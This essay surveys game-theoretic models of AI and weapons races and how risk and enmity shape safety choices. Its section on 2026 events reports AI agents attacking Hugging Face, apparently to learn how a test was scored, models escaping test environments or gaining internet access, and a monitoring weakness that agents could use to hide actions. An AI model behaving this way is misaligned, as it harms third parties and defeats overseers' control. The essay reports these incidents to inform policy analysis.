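It seems obvious that a worse disaster should make competitors more careful. Tan argues that it might make no difference. In his model, two players, such as the United States and China, can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whoever deploys it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The payoffs depend on five quantities:

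- p, the probability that the AI is safe,
- V, the value of a safe AI,
- S, the follower's share of that value,
- D, the cost of a disaster to each player,
- I, the leader's investment.

The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I,

and the follower's is

SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − p)D, is in both formulas, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. As long as S is below one half, leading is better whenever V is above

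I/((1 − 2S)p).

D doesn't appear in this threshold, so the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision.

Suppose the AI has a 0.6 chance of being safe, the prize is 100, a disaster costs each player 1,000, the investment is 10 and the follower gets no share. Leading is worth 60 − 400 − 10 = −350, and following is worth −400. Both players race, although each expects a heavy loss. If the disaster costs 10,000 instead, the payoffs are −3,950 and −4,000, and leading is still better by 50.

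In this example, leading beats following when V is above 16.7, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. The survival threshold, above which deployment would be worthwhile even without a rival, is (10 + 400)/0.6, or about 683. Between the two thresholds, in what he calls the "suicide region", players deploy an AI that they expect to do more harm than good.

The width of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, about 667. If D rises to 10,000, the width grows to about 6,667, because only the survival threshold changes. The paper subtracts the thresholds in the reverse order, which would give a negative width, but its conclusion that the region grows with D is correct.

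This seems to contradict the race model, in which a worse disaster lowers enmity and makes teams more careful. But a team in the race model chooses how safe its own project will be. In Tan's comparison, the AI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it, so a player can only choose whether to go first.

Tan assumes that AI becomes safer with more research time. If the work so far has brought p to 0.6, doubling the total research time would bring it to 0.84. Leading would then be worth −86 and following −160, so both players would be much better off for having waited. But the advantage of leading over following would grow from 50 to 74, so the temptation to go first would be stronger.

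### Who caused it, and who is more careful

Tan lists as a limitation that a disaster might hurt one player more than the other. This wouldn't matter by itself, because each player compares its own two payoffs. If China would lose 1,000 in a disaster and the United States would lose 3,000, each loss still cancels out when that player compares its payoffs.

The incentive to race changes if a player's loss depends on who caused the disaster. If only the leader suffered, following would be worth 0 in the example, and nobody would choose to lead for a payoff of −350. Competitors can therefore have more reason to race to develop a technology that endangers everyone than one that endangers only its maker.

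A penalty that only the leader pays has the same effect. In the example, a fine of 125 for a deployment that goes wrong would have an expected cost of 50, enough to remove the advantage of leading. Tan proposes a much higher figure, twice D, because he wants the leader to wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together. He admits that no company or country could put up that much money in advance. Giving the follower about 42% of the prize would also remove the advantage of leading in the example.

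The disaster also stops cancelling out of the comparison between leading and following if a player thinks its rival is less careful. Suppose a player gives its own AI a 0.6 chance of being safe and its rival's AI a 0.5 chance. Following is now worth −500, so leading is better by 150. A larger disaster widens this gap, and the player would deploy even a worthless AI to keep its rival from going first. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap" and thinks the heads of several AI companies have reasoned this way. Two competitors may each believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

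### The nuclear comparison

For a first strike on a nuclear power, Tan lets p be the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. With the same numbers as before, striking is worth −350, while waiting avoids the war and is worth 0, so the country waits. Striking would be better than waiting only if V were above 683. This threshold rises with D, so the size of the disaster does deter a strike, as the logic of nuclear deterrence requires.

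An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, draws the same contrast. It argues that Washington and Beijing both understand that AGI is unsafe, but each fears the other's success more than that danger, so the prospect of mutual destruction no longer restrains them.

Much of the contrast comes from what each player expects its rival to do. Tan assumes that a nuclear rival will not launch unless it is attacked, and that an AI rival will deploy. A government that felt certain its enemy was about to launch would also gain little by waiting, which is why false warnings of nuclear attack are so dangerous.

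Tan thinks his result also applies to autonomous weapons, space weapons and synthetic biology that could cause a pandemic. He considers AGI the clearest case because a disaster would be global and the prize would go almost entirely to the winner. The paper doesn't estimate payoffs for the other technologies.

Synthetic biology seems to meet only one of the two conditions. A pandemic would harm every competitor, but the second laboratory can usually share in the benefits of a discovery. If it gets half of them, leading has no advantage. Debris from a war in space could damage every country's satellites, but this would be a far smaller disaster than the one Tan fears from AI.

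### If the rival might hold back

The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Suppose instead that it deploys only with probability q, and that both players get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting then costs 400q on average, while racing costs 350. Racing pays only when q is above 0.875, and the size of the disaster matters again:

| Cost of disaster | Leading | Following | Racing pays if q is above |
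|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −30 | −80 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | −350 | −400 | 87.5% |
| 10,000 | −3,950 | −4,000 | 98.75% |

If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, a government should wait if it sees even a 13% chance that its rival will hold back. A government that is more confident in its own technology needs more trust in its rival to wait. If both sides' AI has a 0.9 chance of being safe, the expected loss is 20 from leading and 100 from following, so a government should wait only if it sees at least an 80% chance that its rival will hold back.

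Tan says that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. His result holds if that makes q equal to 1. But the rival's choice also depends on what it expects the other side to do. If each side expects the other to wait, both get 0 and neither gains by deploying. If each expects the other to deploy, both race. The game has two equilibria, like the friends' choice of coffee shop, but here one is far worse for both sides.

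In the example, racing alone is worth −350, less than the 0 each side gets if neither races. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better by racing even if its rival held back. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma and argue that cooperation is the sounder strategy. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, also disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

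The prisoner's dilemma returns if the prize is large enough. At V = 1,000, racing alone is worth 190, more than mutual restraint. Supporters and opponents of racing may therefore agree about the danger but disagree about how much a safe AI would be worth.

### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues at RAND also find that a large shared risk can make restraint stable. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline speed or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets the larger payoff, while the other gets a smaller payoff from adopting the technology later.

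A hypothetical example shows how restraint could become stable in a game of this kind. The country that comes first gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both choose the same speed, each is equally likely to come first, but a country that accelerates alone comes first 75% of the time. An AI developed at the accelerated speed causes both countries an expected loss of X.

If both choose the baseline, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 80 − 0.75X, which is better than 60 only if X is below about 27. If its rival is already accelerating, a country expects 60 − X from joining in and 40 − 0.75X from staying at the baseline, so it joins if X is below 80. There are three possibilities:

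- If X is below 27, both countries accelerate.
- If X is between 27 and 80, they may both hold back or both accelerate, and either outcome is stable.
- If X is above 80, each holds back whatever its rival does.

A shared loss deters in the RAND model because a country's own restraint makes the AI safer, whereas in Tan's comparison restraint doesn't affect safety. Tan explains the disagreement by saying that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins. If he is right, countries should agree on restraint early, while it can still make the AI safer.

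The countries in the RAND model also have the same beliefs about the risk. In the example, a government that thinks X is 10 will accelerate even if its rival thinks X is 100 and holds back. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents a later RAND model, finds that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

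### When can two companies hold back?

Today's AI companies make deployment decisions repeatedly, releasing new models every few months, and can watch what their rivals do. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms continually choose a speed, from 0 to 1, at which to increase their capabilities. Safety research and institutions raise the level of capability that people can handle safely. This safe limit rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. If either firm's capability exceeds the limit, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

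The firms can race at full speed forever or pace themselves. If they pace themselves, the leader slows down to the safe limit while its rival catches up, and then both advance at speed g. A leader somewhat above the limit stops and waits, but one too far above it may prefer to keep racing.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If they pace themselves, profits grow at only g(α − β). If the rate of disaster is the same everywhere above the safe limit, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

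- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

If α is 40% a year, β is 20% and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are disaster rates of 10% and 20% a year. At a disaster rate of 15% a year, with future profits discounted at 30% a year, racing is worth four times a firm's current annual profit and pacing five times. Both firms would prefer to pace themselves, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.

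Tan's model increases the severity of the disaster, while Fudenberg and Koh's increases its probability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger can restrain firms because each can slow down and see whether its rival does the same. The firms can enforce this arrangement by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. The threat is credible when racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival races would then want to race too.

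Secrecy weakens this threat. AI companies often use a model internally before they release it, so a firm can race for some time before its rival notices. In the example with a disaster rate of 15%, pacing can survive a detection delay of about three years, but at 11% it can survive only about six months. Placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest this as one way to make restraint easier.

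The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the harm to everyone else. But the model may favour pauses too much by assuming that safety research advances at a fixed speed. According to *Against racing to AGI*, supporters of racing may argue that progress in AI safety depends on progress in frontier AI. If so, a pause would slow both. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, the lowest disaster rate at which pacing works would rise from 10% to 15%.

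### What one laboratory can achieve alone

The economist Li Gan's November 2026 paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between voluntary restraint and a rule for everyone. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. For example, a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises that chance from 33% to 55%.

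| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by laboratory | 57% |
| A common rule that allows a delay of up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Early arrival brings no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
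| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A single laboratory that slows down to the pace that the unlimited common rule would set achieves only about a quarter of the rule's benefit, because its rivals slow down much less.

Gan explains the race by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule, the delay must reduce cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for the later profits. A laboratory acting alone ignores the losses of the other two, so it requires three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. Competition for the prize adds 7.5 points to the required reduction, bringing it to about 8.3.

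The contest for the prize therefore seems to matter far more than the failure to count others' losses, but the two reinforce each other. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears, but removing it after the other factor accounts for only 39%.

These results are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and on average the contest explains less of the difference than the laboratories' failure to count others' losses.

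Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In the model, raising every laboratory's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduces the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further, but the laboratories respond by racing faster, an example of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

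### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This policy resembles the public-information version of the race model, in which only a developer with a large enough lead can choose complete safety.

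In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an independent investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

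Both companies then slowed some of their work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

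*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the agreement between major laboratories as rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reported that the companies' pledges to slow down had worried some of their startup customers.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks during internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

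The second pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened security and barred the models from the internet. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2, by late November.

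On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay did not follow a safety incident. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, so the company would recover some of the lost time.

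Amodei also wanted a law, because he thought voluntary measures could not make every company comply. He proposed risk assessments before each new round of training, compulsory testing, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on AI that improves itself among the other proposals. OpenAI replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. It had also published figures on how fast its basic training was improving and suggested that all companies use this measure to set a pace.

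### How well do the models explain 2026?

The events of 2026 are a partial test of Tan's views on warning shots, which are serious disasters that don't kill everyone. Tan expects warning shots to have little effect on the race unless they lead to private liability or a shared prize, because they change beliefs about D but not the advantage of leading. After the attack on Hugging Face, a small warning shot, both companies slowed some of their work although neither remedy was in place.

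But the test is weak. The companies were deciding whether to continue training, whereas Tan's model concerns the final decision to deploy AGI. Their incidents could also have harmed them without harming their rivals. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, and each incident could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. Such local harm doesn't cancel in Tan's formulas. The companies may have slowed down because of it, in which case their pauses are weak evidence of how they would treat a shared disaster.

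The pauses also fell short of the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because the companies stopped at different times and never agreed on a common speed. Anthropic's six-week delay was still a real sacrifice, because recent leads have typically lasted about seven weeks and a company could lose first place by pausing even briefly.

### The five questions

1. **How much does the winner gain over the loser?** A company that comes second can usually still sell its product. A country could lose far more, but only if its rival gained a decisive strategic advantage.

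2. **Does a disaster harm all the competitors alike?** Losing control of a superintelligent system would. The incidents of 2026 mainly harmed particular organisations and the companies responsible.

3. **Does cutting safety buy speed?** Yes, at least for some precautions. Anthropic's delay put a price of at least six weeks on one set of them. Other precautions may cost little, and a company whose agents break out of their tests can lose time as well.

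4. **Can only the winner cause the disaster?** No. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a system can do harm before its developer has won anything. Every laboratory that trains highly capable models adds some risk.

5. **How does everyone fare if nobody builds the technology?** They would give up large peaceful benefits, so a permanent ban would cost much more than it would for the hydrogen bomb or mirror life. A pause would cost less and could give safety research time to catch up.

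## How the predictions change with the technology

The race model predicts less danger with fewer teams, less enmity and, in most cases, less knowledge among teams of their own and each other's capabilities. It assumes that the race has exactly one winner, no luck and no option to wait. Frontier AI does not fully fit any of these assumptions, because several companies sell competing AI systems, nobody can be sure which research will pay off, and laboratories have paused their training. Later models of dangerous technologies replace these assumptions, and each one changes some of the predictions.

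### If everyone deploys

In Polborn's model, two or more players each develop and use their own version of a technology. Each player chooses x, the power of its version. For a bomb, x could be the size of the explosion, and for AI it could be how much the system may do without permission. Any version above some critical level destroys everyone, but nobody knows what that level is. The risk to everyone therefore depends on the most reckless player, the one who chooses the highest x.

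If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. With N players, the first one wins with probability

x₁^α/(x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α).

Economists call this a contest function. The exponent α measures how decisive the contest is. Between two rivals, the one whose technology is 10% more powerful wins 52% of the time at α = 1, 68% at α = 8 and 95% at α = 30.

A player gets π for winning, 0 for losing and −1 in a catastrophe. In the race model, π equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity, so a prize one-tenth the size of the loss from a catastrophe (π = 0.1) corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, the model predicts complete safety at this level of enmity.

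In Polborn's model, a player that is more careful than the most reckless one reduces its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. All the players therefore end up equally careful, even if some care much less about winning than others. The player that values the prize most determines how careful they all are.

Suppose all the players are level and this one makes its technology 1% more powerful. Its chance of winning rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. At α = 8, that is 2 points against one rival but only 1.3 points against four. The increase also makes a catastrophe more likely, which would cost the player 1 plus the π/N it expected to win. Dividing the benefit by this cost gives the pressure to be reckless:

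(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N).

With α = 8 and π = 0.1, the pressure is about 0.19 for two players and 0.13 for five. Two players keep increasing power until another 1% would reduce everyone's chance of survival by 0.19%. With five players, each gains less from a small increase because it has four rivals to beat, but each would lose about as much in a catastrophe, since a player's own death is just as bad when more rivals die too.

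If the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to power, two players settle at a risk of 16%. For five players Polborn's formula gives 11%, but it only rules out gains from tiny increases in power. At 11%, a player that raised the risk to 13% would more than double its chance of winning, from 20% to 46%, and would be better off. The lowest risk at which no player would gain from such a jump is about 13%. The risk is still highest with two players, but the difference is smaller than the formula implies.

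A single developer would stay within the range it knew to be safe, since it would win the prize anyway. The danger therefore appears when a second competitor arrives, and then declines as more join.

Decisiveness can matter more than the number of players. With two players and the same small prize, increasing α from 8 to 30 raises the risk from 16% to 42%. If α is high enough, the only equilibrium is maximum recklessness, in which nobody imposes any restrictions.

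Maximum recklessness is an equilibrium whatever the value of α, because a player gains nothing by keeping its restrictions if all its rivals have dropped theirs. The figures of 16% and 13% are therefore the best the players can hope for. Polborn notes that they would reach the best equilibrium if they moved in turn and could see each other's choices, but rivals that work in secret cannot be sure of reaching it.

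### Do more competitors make a race safer?

The race model and Polborn's model make different predictions about the effect of the number of teams because they assume different things about whom carelessness endangers. In the race model, a team's lack of precautions matters only if it wins. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has little to fear from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a reckless player endangers itself whether it wins or loses.

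Polborn has since co-written a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion from his own earlier one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk rises. In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions used no resources directly, so a small firm could be as safe as a large one.

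UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports that in some markets the safest policy could be to limit the number of firms and give each one more resources. The researchers also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed, because private competitors might respond by slowing down. Such a project would add a competitor, so safety depends on a new entrant's motives as well as the number of teams.

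*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that more laboratories mean more danger. If the industry's total hazard at a given research speed stays the same, each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

The right number of competitors also depends on how disasters happen. Polborn's single critical level fits the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because if the largest explosion didn't ignite it, smaller ones wouldn't either. It doesn't fit pathogens, which can escape from each laboratory separately. If accidents were independent, the total risk would be 29% for the two players at 16% each and 50% for the five at 13% each, so the larger group would be more dangerous. Players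 facing independent accidents would choose different levels of risk from these, so the totals show only how the comparison can reverse.

AI could pose two kinds of danger. If any system above a certain capability would escape human control, the risk depends on how capable the most advanced laboratory's system is. If the danger comes from poor security or faulty tests, every laboratory adds to the risk.

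### What luck changes

In the race model, a team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the weaker of two states a chance. A state still scores its capability minus its safety level, but a state with a lead of k wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. The race model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

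Luck makes states more careful because cutting safety no longer guarantees a lead. Take two states that know they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount, and each loss it turns into a win is worth es. It would have won half the time anyway, so the cost is half the amount of the cut. At the equilibrium the two are equal, so mes/4 = 1/2, which gives

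s = 2/(me), with a ceiling of 1.

At e = 1, both states choose full safety if m is 2 or less. The risk of disaster is 60% at m = 5 and 90% at m = 20, and it approaches 100% as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

Luck also affects whether states should know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is always at least as safe when states don't know even their own capabilities as when each knows only its own. But a government can't erase its scientists' knowledge of their own capabilities, so the practical choice is usually between keeping capabilities private and making them public.

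Races are safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless decisiveness (m) is high. In one simulation, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is safer only when m rises above 6. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from states that discover they are nearly level. Luck reduces risk-taking most in these close races, because it makes a small cut in safety much less useful for winning. When capabilities are private, the danger comes largely from weak states that take big risks, and a little luck changes their behaviour less.

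High decisiveness alone doesn't make secrecy much safer. At the same values of μ and e, the original formulas, which assume infinite decisiveness, give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is private or public. At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, public information is clearly safer. Secrecy is much safer only when the capability range is also wide, as in the earlier example with μ = 10.

Nobody can measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident researchers are about what it will take to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and decisiveness had probably risen. If other races follow this pattern, openness is most useful early. Exaggerated claims that a breakthrough is near could also be dangerous, because they make a race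 seem more decisive than it is.

The missile race of the late 1950s shows how secrecy can mislead the side that is ahead. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States quickly built missiles in response. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

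Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing how many missiles it had. The case is better evidence that secrecy increases arsenals than that it reduces precautions, because a country can build more missiles without making each one less safe.

### When the loser's precautions matter

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Let γ be the weight of the winner's safety level in the overall safety of the race, and 1 − γ the weight of the loser's. At γ = 1 only the winner matters, as in the race model, and at γ = 0.5 both matter equally. For two teams with no information about capabilities and no luck, the safety level becomes

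s = μ/(2e) × [1 − e(1 − γ)], with a ceiling of 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% if only the winner matters and 75% if both matter equally. At e = 0.5, the same change raises the risk from zero to 25%.

The danger grows because each team's precautions now also make its rival's victory more likely to end well. A team with an enmity of e = 1 places no value on that, so it takes fewer precautions. If enmity is zero, a team cares about a safe outcome whoever wins, and γ makes no difference.

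This change applies to any technology that is dangerous during development. State biological weapons programmes and pathogen research are the clearest examples, but nuclear tests and frontier AI also fit. The change doesn't apply to the risk that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because a second bomb would have added almost nothing to that risk.

The formula probably understates the danger from laboratories. It averages the two teams' safety levels, so a losing team that is as careful as the winner adds no risk. But a second laboratory, however careful, is another place where an accident can happen.

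### The option to wait

A team in the race model makes a single decision, but the two states in Stafford and colleagues' 2022 draft repeatedly choose whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state's knowledge has three levels, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or it may be able to deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe and always works.

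A state gets 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, which is the race model's scale shifted down by 1. If the race never ends because nobody succeeds, each state gets −q, which is worse than winning but better than losing. The race model has no payoff for this permanent stalemate.

But this stalemate never happens in equilibrium. Once a state has mastered the technology, it can win without any risk, so it always deploys. States wait only so that they can deploy more safely later. Such waiting resembles a pause in AI training more than the decision to give up mirror life, which scientists saw little reason to want even if they could make it safely.

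The option to wait explains risk compensation, the earlier finding that safer technology can increase total risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at the second level of knowledge, and the laggard is at the first. The table shows what the states do as the risk of deploying the most powerful available version changes. The totals follow from the chances of success and progress in the example.

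| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Leader | Laggard | If the laggard catches up | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 17% | Deploys its most powerful version | Deploys its most powerful version | Both deploy their most powerful version | 18% |
| Between about 17% and 20% | Deploys a weaker version | Waits | Both deploy their most powerful version | 9–10% |
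| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Both deploy a weaker version | 4% |

Suppose safety researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16%. Both states then stop waiting, and the total risk rises from 4% to 17% even though each deployment is safer. If the researchers reduced the risk to 5%, the lowest value in the example, the total would still be about 5%, slightly higher than the original 4%.

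Stafford and colleagues suggest that safety researchers sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on a less powerful version so that states have a reason to choose it. This doesn't mean they consider safety research harmful. When enmity is high, states may deploy the most powerful version anyway, and any improvement in its safety helps. Stafford and colleagues assume that states reach the safest equilibrium available, so a real race could be more dangerous than their results suggest.

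The option to wait also changes the effect of a close race. When capabilities are public in the race model, narrowing the gap always increases the danger until the gap closes completely. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard may hold back because it doesn't much mind losing or because its crude technology is unlikely to work. If neither applies, it may gamble, and catching up then makes it safer. In one of their examples, a laggard's best version has an 11% risk of disaster, but a state with more knowledge could get the same performance at a risk of 1%.

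If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, a close race is safer than one in which one side lags. Otherwise, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger increases when it catches up. Other countries might be tempted to help the laggard catch up in the first case, or to help the leader pull further ahead in the second. Stafford and colleagues think it may be more effective to reduce enmity or to discourage both sides from deploying the riskiest technology.

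The results are similar when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. The main difference is that a state no longer has a reason to deploy early to prevent its rival from causing one.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this last kind, where a careless company harms only itself. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

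In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

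Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Players who tied for first place also faced a risk, but losers did not.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The first result is surprising because the financial incentives differed greatly. Over an average race of nine rounds, a player who always chose unsafe development against a rival who never did would expect about 49 points at a maximum risk of 60%, but only 12 at 90%. If both players always chose safe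 development, each would earn 59.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that participants weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group's results are hard to interpret because a figure caption and the statistics in the paper conflict. According to the caption, unsafe choices were more common at the two higher risks than at 10%, but the signs of the statistical results imply they were less common.

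The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers planned after seeing the main results. The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their rivals. When both players had been level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose unsafe development next.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safely, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival played safe, being further behind was estimated to lower the odds of another unsafe choice.

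The experiment gives some support to the idea that laggards take more risks, but it doesn't test the race model's shared loss, because neither player's carelessness could ruin the other. The setup is closer to the model in *To regulate or not*, in which a disaster harms only the unsafe participant who causes it. A similar experiment could test shared loss by making either player's setback wipe out both players' earnings.

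### Which advice carries over?

The advice to have fewer teams, less information and less enmity applies to some technologies better than others.

| Technology | Fewer teams | Less information about rivals | Less enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic bomb | Little effect on the risk of ignition | Harmful: the Americans overestimated Germany | Helpful in principle, but hardly possible during the war |
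| Nuclear weapons after 1945 | Helpful: every arsenal can start a war | Often harmful, as in the missile race | Helpful |
| State biological weapons | Helpful: every laboratory can have an accident | Harmful: secrecy made false suspicions harder to disprove | Helpful, but doesn't prevent ordinary negligence |
| Pathogen research | Helpful for the riskiest experiments | Depends on what laboratories share | Little effect, because enmity is already low |
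| Frontier AI | Probably helpful, but two close rivals may be worse than several | Depends on luck, the gap between rivals and what they share | Helpful, especially between governments |

Limiting the number of teams is good advice when each team adds its own chance of an accident, as each laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens does. The advice is less certain for frontier AI, because a merger that leaves two equal competitors could intensify their competition, as in Polborn's model, or give them more to spend on safety, as in his later work with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Which effect is larger depends on whether the firms neglect safety because they lack resources or because restrictions would make their products less powerful.

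The prediction that **less information** makes a race safer carries over least well. The Americans didn't know how much progress their rivals had made, so they overestimated Germany in the 1940s and the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and hurried to catch up with rivals that were behind them.

The danger also depends on what information competitors share. A laboratory that publishes a method for making a virus more transmissible shows its rivals how far it has got, but also shows other people how to make the virus. Laboratories can share their assessments of the danger without the method, which would also reduce the unilateralist's curse.

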